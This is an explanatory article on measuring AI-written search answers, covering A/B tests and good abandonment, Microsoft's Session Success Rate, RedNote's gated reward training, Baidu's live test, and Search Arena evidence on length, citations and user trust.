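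Most of the trends that product teams see in the first few days are noise, though. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups get exactly the same version. The estimated effect on a metric starts well below zero and climbs steadily for four days, as if users were warming to a new feature. The first day's estimate rests on few users, so it can be far off in either direction. Even with no real effect, it has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of the results after three weeks. As more users arrive, the estimate drifts back towards the true value, and someone who hopes the feature will succeed can easily mistake that drift for growing popularity.

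They could not find an experiment in which novelty or learning had turned a significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. That is a good reason to stop a clearly harmful test early. I would be less sure of this for AI answers, since people may need weeks to learn which answers they can trust, and the 2012 finding came from more conventional changes to websites.

### Why interleaving doesn't work for a written answer

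For ranked lists of links, search companies can use interleaving, which is more sensitive than an A/B test. It merges the results of two ranking systems into one list and credits each click to the system that supplied the result. In one common version, the systems take turns adding their highest-ranked result that is not already on the list. If people click more often on one system's results, that system is probably better. Each user sees results from both systems at once, so differences between users matter much less than in an A/B test.

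In *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (2012), Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues already called interleaving increasingly popular. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests in ten experiments with shopping searches. According to *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025), the oldest merging method can give biased results when the two lists are almost identical and one is only shifted slightly.

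A list of links still makes sense if the third link comes from a different system. In a written answer, alternating sentences from two models could repeat or contradict each other, and the user would be judging a text that neither model wrote. There may also be no click to credit to either model. A company could interleave the links that an answer cites, but this would test the retrieval but not the writing. It could instead show two complete answers side by side, as Search Arena does, but then users have to make a comparison they didn't ask for. Companies such as Baidu and RedNote in China therefore rely on A/B tests to test AI answers in ordinary use, and they need metrics that work when users don't click.

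### Good abandonment

Search companies had this problem long before AI answers. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page met the user's need without a click or another query. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" sees the exchange rate and leaves. Li and colleagues, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned queries from its logs in the autumn of 2008, with 400 each from phones and computers in the United States and Japan and 1,000 each in China. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

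Li and colleagues judged from the text of each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. For phones, the answer was yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned queries in the United States, 49.8% in China and 32.3% in Japan. For computers, the figures were 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%. These are upper limits, because the actual page often lacked the answer. When they checked the pages Google had returned, on average 70% of these potentially answerable queries on phones, and 56% on computers, were clearly or possibly answered.

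Nobody asked the users, however, and one of the three researchers found from his own search that such judgments can easily be wrong. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui", the abbreviation of a team's name, to find out which university the letters stood for. He saw the name on the results page and put his phone away without clicking. Li and colleagues would normally have classed this search as an attempt to reach a website, and the lack of a click as a failure.

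Later researchers tried to identify good abandonment from users' behaviour. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams and colleagues (2016) pointed out that most measures of satisfaction relied on clicks and the time spent on the pages people opened, which don't exist when nobody clicks. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa and colleagues (2016) noted that earlier studies had focused on predicting good abandonment offline. An A/B test, however, needs a metric that a company can calculate automatically for every user in both groups.

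### Session Success Rate

Microsoft's latest attempt at such a metric is Session Success Rate, described in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). They had people judge recorded searches, then trained models to predict those judgments from searchers' behaviour. They describe Microsoft's own production experiments but don't name the search engine.

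Trained judges watched video recordings of complete search sessions and looked at the sequence of queries, the clicks and the time spent on each page, with personal information protected. At least two judges assessed each query and each session. Microsoft included a higher share of phone sessions and sessions with several queries than ordinary traffic contains, because these are harder to interpret.

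| | Judged successful | Judged unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Abandoned queries | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |
| All queries | 5,692 (82.4%) | 1,212 (17.6%) |

More than half of the abandoned queries had succeeded, so counting every one as a failure would misclassify most of them. The sample included extra difficult sessions, so these percentages do not describe Microsoft's users as a whole.

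The videos served only to create the labels. During an A/B test, the model uses signals the search engine can record automatically, such as clicks, scrolling, which parts of the page were visible and how long the user stayed. It also compares the meaning of successive queries to detect when someone is rephrasing a failed search. For a query with a click, a longer stay on the opened page and no such rephrasing count towards success. For an abandoned query, it suggests success if the user spent a meaningful amount of time on the results page but did not immediately scroll down, search deep into the results or rephrase the question. No single signal is enough, since a long stay, for example, can mean that the user is reading a good answer or hunting for one. Scrolling and rephrasing help to tell these apart.

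The model labels each query as a success (1) or a failure (0), and the score for a session is the average of its labels:

SSRₛ = (1/nₛ) Σ ŷₛᵢ

Here nₛ is the number of queries in session s, and ŷₛᵢ is the predicted label of query i. A session with two failed queries followed by a successful one therefore scores one third. Hwang and colleagues also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but of the three methods, the average best matched the judges' view of whole sessions. More complicated formulas were only slightly more accurate and were harder to check.

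### How well the model matches the judges

Since most searches succeed, a model could get 82.4% of the queries right by calling every one a success. Hwang and colleagues therefore mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly. Calling every query a success scores 0.50. On data it had not seen in training, their model scored 0.75 for all queries and 0.68 for abandoned ones. An earlier rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45, worse than guessing. Their model scored 0.68 for whole sessions.

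On the full sample, the new model does slightly worse than the old rule of treating every click as a success and every abandonment as a failure. By the counts in the table, that rule would correctly label 82.3% of the successes and 73.2% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.78. Hwang and colleagues argue that the rule isn't a suitable comparison, because it cannot tell good clicks from bad ones or good abandonments from bad ones. That is a fair argument for a search engine with AI answers. If a better answer leads people to read instead of click, the rule will count every satisfied reader as a new failure, however well it does on today's mix of searches. The case for Session Success Rate depends on its score of 0.68 for abandoned queries, where the click rule can only score 0.50.

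A score of 0.68 still leaves many errors, which make real changes look smaller. If the model correctly labels a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, and the new version changes neither share, then a true change of d in the success rate appears as (a + b − 1)d. With a balanced accuracy of 0.75, a + b is 1.5, so an improvement of one percentage point appears as half a point. All else equal, detecting half a point takes four times as many users as detecting a whole point. Among abandoned queries, only about a third of a real improvement would be visible.

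### Agreement with sessions per user

Hwang and colleagues next checked whether the metric moves in the right direction when Microsoft changes the search engine. They took 12 A/B tests in which sessions per user had changed significantly and treated the direction of that change as correct.

| Type of change | Agreed | Inconclusive | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
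| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All 12 tests | 7 | 4 | 1 |

This is encouraging for changes to ranking and presentation, where the metric gave a clear result in six tests and agreed with sessions per user in all six. For other changes, such as broader changes to the interface or advertising, it agreed once and disagreed once, which is no evidence either way. Sessions per user is also only a proxy. People may return to a search engine out of habit or because it came with their computer, and a change that makes them return more often has not necessarily given them better answers.

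Two of Microsoft's experiments show what Session Success Rate can add. In one, a new ranking model increased clicks, but fewer searches seemed to succeed without a click, and Session Success Rate showed no significant improvement overall. In the other, a click-based measure got worse while successful searches without a click increased. A team that relied on clicks might have released the first change and rejected the second, but Microsoft's team investigated both further. We don't know which decision would have been right for users, but the team could see that the first change brought more clicks and apparently fewer answers found on the page, and that the second did the reverse.

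In a separate set of about 4,000 experiments, Session Success Rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. Microsoft keeps the actual percentages confidential, but if sessions per user changed significantly in 6% of the experiments, for example, Session Success Rate did so in about 15%. Hwang and colleagues make clear that this does not mean a company needs 2.5 times fewer users, but they report that Microsoft was able to run smaller tests and make decisions faster.

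It also doesn't show how many of the additional results were correct. A metric that varied only by chance would still show a statistically significant change in about 5% of experiments, and one that responded to harmless changes in scrolling would do so more often. The paper's only evidence about direction comes from the 12 tests, which cover a tiny and unusual selection of experiments.

Layout changes are a particular risk with AI answers. Suppose a new design puts a longer answer at the top of the page, so satisfied readers have to scroll to finish it. The model may treat that scrolling as a sign that they are looking for something better. If it mislabels an additional 2% of successful searches, a measured success rate of 85% falls by 1.7 points even though nobody is less satisfied. By the sample-size formula, that false drop could easily be statistically significant in a test with a few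 tens of thousands of users per group, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in it.

Microsoft does not use the metric when a new version changes whether the search engine can record the necessary signals, and it checks that both groups have similar coverage. These checks can catch missing data, but they would not necessarily catch a change in what scrolling indicates. To catch such changes, Hwang and colleagues recommend that people regularly review new recordings. They also caution that their data come from a search engine in transition, which shows ordinary results alongside generated answers, so the model may not work as well for a product that only gives AI answers.

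The judges inferred from screen recordings whether a search had succeeded, and nobody asked the person who made it. Someone who reads a false answer, believes it and closes the page can look just like someone who got a correct one, and more recordings would not solve this problem. Microsoft uses Session Success Rate alongside its older measures, but a company that wanted to know whether the answers were true would still have to check them separately.

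## Baidu and RedNote: A/B tests of AI search answers

Two Chinese companies have published A/B tests of AI-written answers in ordinary search traffic. Baidu runs one of China's largest search engines. RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese) is a social platform where people search other users' posts as well as the web. In both tests, people who got the new AI answers changed or repeated their queries less often. Better answers should have that effect, but wrong answers that people believe would have it too.

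### How RedNote trained its model

RedNote's test is easier to interpret because both groups got answers from versions of the same model that differed only in the last stage of training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the new stage, which started with a model RedNote had already fine-tuned on good examples. For each query, the model wrote 16 answers and a reward system scored them. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for that query. The queries came from 500,000 real searches, including some that users had complained about.

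The reward system has two layers. The first contains nine minimum requirements, four of them about facts. The opening sentence must not contain obvious fabrications, individual claims must be accurate, anything the model adds from its own knowledge must be correct, and the model must decline to answer when it has no evidence. The other five cover consistency, basic quality, repetition across a conversation, format and length. Wu and colleagues say this layer also protects safety, but none of the nine requirements deals specifically with dangerous advice. The second layer scores eleven qualities that make an answer useful, such as addressing what the user asked and putting the main point first.

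Simple rules check format and length, and a language model judges everything else. RedNote calibrated these judgments against human experts. One group of annotators saw only the query and the answer, as a user would. Another also saw the judge model's reasoning and evidence, which made subtle errors easier to catch but could lead annotators to trust the judge too much. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' in 92.9% of cases about made-up information in the opening sentence, but in only 78.2% of cases about self-contradiction. For pairs of answers to the same query, the full reward system's ranking matched the experts' preference about 86% of the time.

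### The gate

If the scores were simply added up, the model could raise the easy ones and neglect the facts. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the two layers:

reward = B × U

U is a weighted average of the usefulness scores. B is the gate, calculated from the nine requirement scores s₁ to s₉, each between 0 and 1:

B = [(s₁ + 0.01)/1.01 × … × (s₉ + 0.01)/1.01]^(1/9)

The 0.01 keeps training stable when a score is zero. An answer that meets every requirement has a B of 1. One complete failure lowers B to (0.01/1.01)^(1/9), or about 0.60, and two failures lower it to about 0.36.

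Suppose a plain answer meets all nine requirements and scores 0.65 for usefulness, so its reward is 0.65. A more appealing answer scores 0.95 for usefulness but completely fails one requirement because it contains an invented claim. Its reward is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is lower than the plain answer's. If RedNote had simply averaged the two layers, the plain answer would have scored 0.83 and the appealing one 0.92, so training would have favoured the answer with the invented claim.

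The gate lowers the reward for trading accuracy for appeal, but a useful enough answer can still make up for a failed requirement. If the plain answer scored only 0.50 for usefulness, the invented one would get the higher reward, 0.57 to 0.50. Each failure has a limited effect because B averages over nine requirements; with only three, a single failure would lower B to 0.21. An invention in the opening sentence would probably fail two requirements, which would reduce the invented answer's reward to 0.34.

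### RedNote's results, offline and live

Before the live test, the gated model's average score for avoiding made-up claims was 0.984, up from 0.918 for the original model, and its usability score was 0.910, up from 0.794. These scores came from the same reward system RedNote used in training, so they would probably have risen even if users saw no improvement. A version trained on a weighted sum of the scores reached 0.971 and 0.860. Wu and colleagues argue that this version sacrificed the minimum requirements for usefulness, but it beat the original model on those requirements too. A blind comparison on 1,000 queries is stronger evidence, because experts preferred the gated model's answers more often than those of the alternatives.

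In its live test, RedNote compared the new model with the fine-tuned one already in use. It assigned users to groups by hashing their user IDs, which made the assignment effectively random. Each group received 10% of traffic over the same period.

| Metric | Definition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consumption rate | Share of sessions in which the user spends more than 5 seconds on the answer | Up 1.03% |
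| Skip rate | Share of sessions in which the user scrolls past within 1.5 seconds | Down |
| Re-search rate | How often users rephrase the query immediately after seeing the answer | Down 2.81% |
| Bad-case rate | Share of answers with severe faults, such as safety risks or obvious inventions, estimated from a daily human audit | Stayed very low |

These changes are relative, so if 70% of sessions counted as valid consumption before, a 1.03% rise would bring the figure to about 70.7%. Wu and colleagues give a typical 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 percentage points for this metric, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

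The offline gains look much larger. The reward system's score for avoiding made-up information closed four fifths of its gap to a perfect score. The two kinds of result aren't directly comparable, but the difference may be partly because users don't notice many of the errors the reward system penalises.

In one example from the paper, a user asked in January 2026 when they could listen to a new song for free, and the old model told them to tune in to a radio premiere in August 2025. The user would probably notice the date and search again. In another example, a user asked about tumour-like bumps on a succulent's leaves. The old model correctly named the disease as anthracnose but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics. Anthracnose is fungal, and the new model recommended a fungicide. If the user read the old answer for a minute, bought the antibiotics and never searched again, the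 answer would count as a success on the first three metrics.

The published live results also don't show whether the gate itself helped users, because they compare the gated model only with the one it replaced. The version trained on a weighted sum might have produced the same gain.

### Baidu's test

Baidu tested a much bigger change, described in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The new system divides the work among four agents, which are language models with separate roles. One judges how hard the query is, one breaks hard queries into steps, one searches and runs other tools, and one writes the answer. To work out whether Emperor Wu of Han or Julius Caesar was older, and by how much, the system looks up each man's dates and calculates the difference.

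Professional annotators first compared results from Baidu's AI search with those from its older web search, without being told which was which. The score was the AI search's wins minus its losses, divided by all comparisons. It was 0% for simple queries, 5% for moderately complex ones and 13% for complex ones. A score of 13% could mean 40 wins, 33 ties and 27 losses in 100 comparisons. The annotators could probably often guess which system was which, since a written answer looks different from a list of links.

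Baidu then ran an A/B test against the older system on 1% of its search traffic. Changed queries fell by 1.45%, while page views rose by 1.04%, daily active users by 1.85% and time spent (dwell time) by 0.52%. Li and colleagues report that all four changes were statistically significant. They do not break the results down by difficulty, so the live test cannot confirm that complex queries benefited most.

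The rise in daily active users is probably the best of these results for Baidu. The metric resembles Bing's sessions per user, because it rises when people use search on more days. The increase is surprisingly large, at more than seven times the standard deviation in Kohavi's model of how Bing's experiments affected sessions per user. Replacing web search with AI answers is a far bigger change than most Bing experiments tested, so the effect may be real. But people may have come back out of curiosity, or the AI group may have contained more active users from the start.

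A company can check for the second problem by running an A/A test first. *AGR* (2026), which describes a new retrieval method for a search service, reports a seven-day A/A test followed by a seven-day A/B test. It also gives confidence intervals, such as 0.20% to 1.13% for the 0.69% fall in rephrased queries. Li and colleagues report neither an A/A test nor confidence intervals, and don't explain how they assigned users.

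The extra page views may reflect the extra active users. If both figures are totals for the group, page views per active user fell by about 0.8% (1.0104 / 1.0185 ≈ 0.992).

Li and colleagues also describe a way to train the answer-writing model on users' reactions. After some smoothing, the reward is (likes − dislikes)/(page views + clicks). This formula has no term for accuracy, so a made-up answer that users liked would score well, although a separate stage of training teaches the model to cite the right documents.

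### Why fewer searches can mean several things

Li and colleagues do not define a changed query. *HyFormer* (2026), which reports tests on the search service of the Chinese video app Douyin, gives a formula for a similar metric. The formula divides the number of distinct user-query pairs in which the user refined the query by the total number of distinct pairs. The paper's example is someone who searches for "iPhone" and then for "iPhone 17 Pro", which the formula treats as a bad experience. That makes sense if the first results were too general, but not if a written answer compared several iPhones and the user made progress by looking up the one they liked.

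People may also search less because they are tired of waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site for comparing chatbots, where congestion slowed some answers regardless of the question. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, or about 5.5% of the usual rate. If Baidu's users reacted the same way, a wait about 20% longer would explain the whole drop in changed queries. Delay matters more for Baidu than for RedNote because Baidu compared AI answers with ordinary web search, which normally responds faster. RedNote's two versions used the same underlying model, so their speeds should have differed mainly if one wrote longer answers.

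Misplaced trust is harder to rule out. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 people chose between pairs of cars using either ordinary search or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Those with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer queries and were more satisfied. They did about as well as the others when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. On the last pair, the tool tended to mix up a car's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but a user who gets a confident wrong answer still has little reason to search again.

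*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, found that links and citations increased trust in AI answers even when the links and citations were incorrect or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), even random citations increased trust, but people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

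### Why reading time and page views are ambiguous

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University and Baidu tested how well users' behaviour reflects their satisfaction. They collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine whose users had rated, from 1 to 5, the AI summary above the results. On the 1,318 searches set aside for testing, a rule based on dwell time had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and one based on clicks and rephrased queries had a correlation of 0.18. The dwell-time rule therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings.

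In one of these searches, a user looked up "Conference poster layout", viewed the summary for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". Under RedNote's definitions, the long view would count as a success and the new query possibly as a failure. The user's feedback suggests the opposite. They complained that the summary was too wordy but did not say it was not what they wanted, and the second query seems to build on a layout the summary recommended.

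A metric that correlates weakly for individual searches can still be useful in an A/B test, because random errors largely cancel out over millions of searches. But the errors don't cancel out if the new version changes what the behaviour means, as with scrolling at Bing. For example, longer answers could raise dwell time without being better. RedNote's valid consumption rate could fall with shorter answers, because someone who finds the main point in three seconds and leaves satisfied (good abandonment) doesn't reach the five-second threshold. The skip rate can't show whether that person was satisfied, because it comes from the same timer.

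Page views can rise because people are interested or because they are struggling, as the Bing fault that raised queries showed. At Baidu, changed queries fell while page views and active users rose, so frustration probably doesn't explain the overall result. All of these changes could come from either a real improvement or misplaced trust in the answers.

Wang and colleagues had a trained language model interpret the behaviour together with the query and the text of the summary, and achieved a correlation of 0.46. But even a perfect measure of satisfaction might be a poor guide to accuracy. In their data, automated scores for whether the summary was supported by its sources correlated with users' ratings at only about 0.03 to 0.08. The automated scores contain errors, which would weaken the correlation, but there is little sign here that users rewarded well-supported answers.

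### Accuracy, long-run effects and failed experiments

RedNote's bad-case rate is the only one of the eight live metrics in the two tests that involves anyone checking the answers, and it covers only severe faults. RedNote would have to check about 40,000 answers per group to reliably detect a rise in bad answers from 1% to 1.2%, according to the sample-size formula in the Bing section. Neither company reports what share of the answers shown in its live test were correct.

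*GUIDE* (2026), which tests a system for correcting misspelt Chinese queries, shows that a live test can include such a check. During a ten-day A/B test in September 2025, annotators examined random samples of queries and found that the new system had reduced the misspelling rate from 2.58% to 0.86%. Monthly checks after the release showed that the improvement lasted. Spelling is much easier to check than a medical or legal answer, but Baidu and RedNote could have had experts verify a few thousand answers from each group.

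Neither company says how long its test ran or what happened to users afterwards. RedNote ran its test in 2026 and published the paper that March, so the test can't have lasted more than about three months. Users might take longer than that to discover they had acted on bad advice, and some would never connect the problem with the search.

Without baselines, the size of the effects is hard to judge. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025), a paper about query suggestions in Baidu's AI assistant, gives only percentage changes and cites company policy as the reason for omitting actual click rates. In Baidu's search test, a 1.45% drop would be 0.29 percentage points if users had changed one query in five, but 0.07 points if they had changed one in twenty.

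Both papers describe a successful system, and neither reports how many other versions the company tested live. If a company tested 20 versions that made no difference, it would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one statistically significant improvement on a given metric. RedNote's confidence interval is narrow enough that such a chance result is an unlikely explanation for its rise in valid consumption. Baidu gives only a 5% significance threshold, so readers can't rule out chance in the same way.

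## Search Arena: blind votes on answers with citations

On Search Arena, people say which of two answers they prefer, whereas Baidu and RedNote had to infer this from people's behaviour. The researchers behind the site have published thousands of these votes. Longer answers tended to win, and citations were associated with more votes even when the cited pages did not support the text.

A visitor types their own question, and two search-augmented models, language models that retrieve and cite web pages, answer side by side. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. The visitor can open the links, ask follow-up questions and vote at any point for the first answer, the second, a tie or "both are bad". Each company formats its citations differently, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, so the site randomly showed some answers in a standard format. Arena, the organisation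 that runs the site, says this had little effect on the ranking.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations from the site's first seven weeks, between March and May 2025. The conversations involved 11,650 users in 136 countries and 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Users voted in 12,652 of the conversations. During those weeks, no company had early access to the data or tested an unreleased model on the site.

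Real users asked their own questions, but they had chosen to visit a site for comparing AI models, and about half of the conversations have no vote. The largest group of English prompts, 22%, compared technology products. The voters may therefore know more about technology than most search engine users.

### What people asked, and how benchmarks compared

Only 19.3% of Search Arena prompts were factual lookups, such as who invented something or when an event happened. Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts, after checking that its labels agreed well with their own. The average prompt was 57 words long, compared with 16 for SimpleQA and 103 for BrowseComp. More than a fifth of the conversations continued beyond the first answer, which neither benchmark allows for.

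The researchers also had language models look for differences between the sets of prompts, then tested those differences on samples of 100 prompts. About 80% of BrowseComp questions read like puzzles or investigations, compared with 3% of Search Arena prompts. Users asked for recent information in 35% of the sampled Search Arena prompts, compared with 7% for SimpleQA. In SimpleQA, 97% of questions called for one verifiable answer, but so did 43% of the Search Arena prompts. That is more than twice the share of factual lookups, so the finding that only a fifth of real prompts are factual depends on how narrowly one defines "factual".

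To see whether benchmarks would have predicted the votes, Miroyan and colleagues ran ten of the models, with search switched on, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Model | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate, factual lookup and synthesis | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| Sonar Pro (large search setting) | 63.7% | 59.9% | 93.2% |
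| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 42.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o (large search setting) | 34.8% | 36.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

All ten models scored between 89% and 93% on SimpleQA, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the scores barely distinguished them. BrowseComp scores didn't either, because all of them were close to zero. Users, however, had clear preferences. GPT-4o mini did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA but won less than half as often as Gemini did in the blind votes.

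Prompt type can't fully explain this, because the gap was just as large when users wanted a fact or a summary of facts. Either their factual questions were harder than SimpleQA's, or they were voting on something other than accuracy.

Arena-Hard, a benchmark that needs no live users, matched the Search Arena win rates more closely than SimpleQA did. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the win rates, compared with 0.58 for SimpleQA. Both figures are rough because they cover only ten models, but they suggest that a company could get closer to users' preferences by testing on more realistic prompts.

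### How votes become scores

A model's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it happened to face. Search Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise votes into one strength score per system. If A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins a vote between them, leaving out ties, is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance, a convention borrowed from chess ratings. The calculation finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so it can compare two models that have rarely been paired.

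Reversing the formula gives A's lead as 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is A's share of the votes. Arena reported that in the first 7,000 votes, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro won 53% of its direct contests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.53/0.47), or about 21 points.

If the 53% came from 400 votes, the standard error would be √(0.53 × 0.47/400), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 58%. Sonar could then be anywhere from 13 rating points behind to 55 ahead, so the votes would not show which model ranked higher. At the same win rate, the interval would exclude a tie only with about 1,060 votes or more. In the full dataset, Gemini led by 1150.6 to 1150.1, effectively a draw.

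Arena's early results were also misleading about the effect of retrieving more text from the web. In the first 7,000 votes, Perplexity's Sonar Pro did about equally well with medium and large search settings, and the basic Sonar model beat Sonar Pro with the large setting 60% of the time. Arena suggested that more retrieved text might even make answers worse. In the full dataset, Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests with the large setting and 57.6% with the medium one, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4o, the setting made no significant difference.

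More votes can't fix every problem with a single score. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number describes how a system does against every opponent. In the early data, a version of GPT-4o that was given the user's country beat the version without it in 58% of their direct contests, but ranked below it overall. Performance can also differ between tasks in ways that an overall score doesn't show. Sonar Pro with the large setting was 51 points behind the leader on factual lookups and summaries, but level with the best on everything else. A company building a tool for quick facts would need the first result, and could easily miss it in the overall ranking.

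### What predicted a win

To find out what people voted for, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the formula. For length, it becomes:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (s_A − s_B) + γx

Here p is the probability that A wins, s_A and s_B are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale, and x is the standardized difference in length between the two answers. The coefficient γ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. If the two models are equally strong, a one-unit increase in x multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ.

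| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citing technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citing blogs and forums | 0.061 | 52% |
| Citing social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Length and the number of citations each had a significant effect in Arena's analysis of the first 7,000 votes, even when it included both along with the types of source. Analyzed separately, the two could reflect the same preference, since a longer answer has room for more links. The types of source mattered much less.

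The result for Wikipedia is surprising, but users may have had good reasons for their votes. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user asked about sports news, and the losing answer cited Wikipedia while the winning one cited a news outlet's sports pages.

Models that reason through a problem before answering also tended to do well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro each won about two thirds of their contests. But Sonar Pro came third without this kind of reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, won just under half.

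Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, apparently because they discarded irrelevant pages. So although answers with more citations generally got more votes, a model could win often without citing the most sources.

### Whether the cited pages supported the claims

To see whether users voted for answers whose citations let them check the claims, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight prompt categories and downloaded more than 20,000 web pages. After they excluded conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, about 780 conversations remained.

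The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and matched each claim to the link beside it. It then read the linked page and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these classifications. The researchers then counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the counts to the voting formula.

An answer with more irrelevant citations was about as likely to gain votes as one with more supporting citations (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but there may have been too few to detect whether users minded them.

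Some of the citations labeled irrelevant were less misleading than that sounds. The page might cover a related subject, or the claim might go slightly beyond what was on the page. A claim can also be true even if the cited page does not prove it. In other cases, the model had invented a connection between the claim and the source.

The votes don't show how many people opened the links. Someone who never clicks can't distinguish a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, so the two probably have similar effects on votes. Checking every link would defeat much of the purpose of an AI search engine, so most users probably have to trust the citations. That makes it more important for the company to check them.

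### Earlier evidence on citations and trust

The gap between how useful an answer seems and how well its citations support it appeared in the first AI search engines. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 questions in early 2023. Paid raters judged how useful each answer was and then compared its sentences with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are no guide to current products.

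The systems with more accurate citations also seemed less useful. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5). YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest usefulness rating (4.62). Across the four systems, the correlation between citation accuracy and rated usefulness was −0.96.

A correlation from four systems is fragile, and it does not show that raters liked bad citations. Liu and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, that some systems copied heavily from their sources. A copied sentence nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution, which the raters rightly found unhelpful.

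YouChat's result also complicates the finding that people prefer more citations. Its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences, a far smaller share than for the other three, yet raters found its answers the most useful. A fluent, relevant answer can apparently make up for weak sourcing, at least when people rate answers one at a time.

*Human Trust in AI Search* reports a randomised experiment that isolates the effect of citations on people's opinions of an answer, which neither of the other two studies can do. In the spring of 2024, 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI search to nine set questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants saw the same text with or without links. Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale.

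The researchers also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those who saw the same text without them, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the Search Arena votes are that links alone increase trust, but the effect was small. The test of bad links was also fairly mild, since the researchers changed only one per answer. Participants rated answers to questions they hadn't asked, so they had less reason to check the answers than someone about to act on the advice.

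### Counting facts instead of votes

If people vote for informative answers, the answer with more of the important facts should usually win. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues tested this in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), using 5,103 Search Arena contests in which each model gave a single answer.

For each question, GPT-4.1 used the cited web pages and both answers to list about 12 facts that a good answer should contain. It then checked which facts each answer included, with credit for partial matches. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers called a tie if the two answers' scores differed by no more than 0.07.

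In the 3,475 contests where users chose a winner, the fact count matched their choice in 1,862, favored the other answer in 817, and produced a tie in 796. Excluding ties, it matched the user's choice about 70% of the time. With ties included, it matched in 54.7% of cases when users preferred the first answer and 52.5% when they preferred the second.

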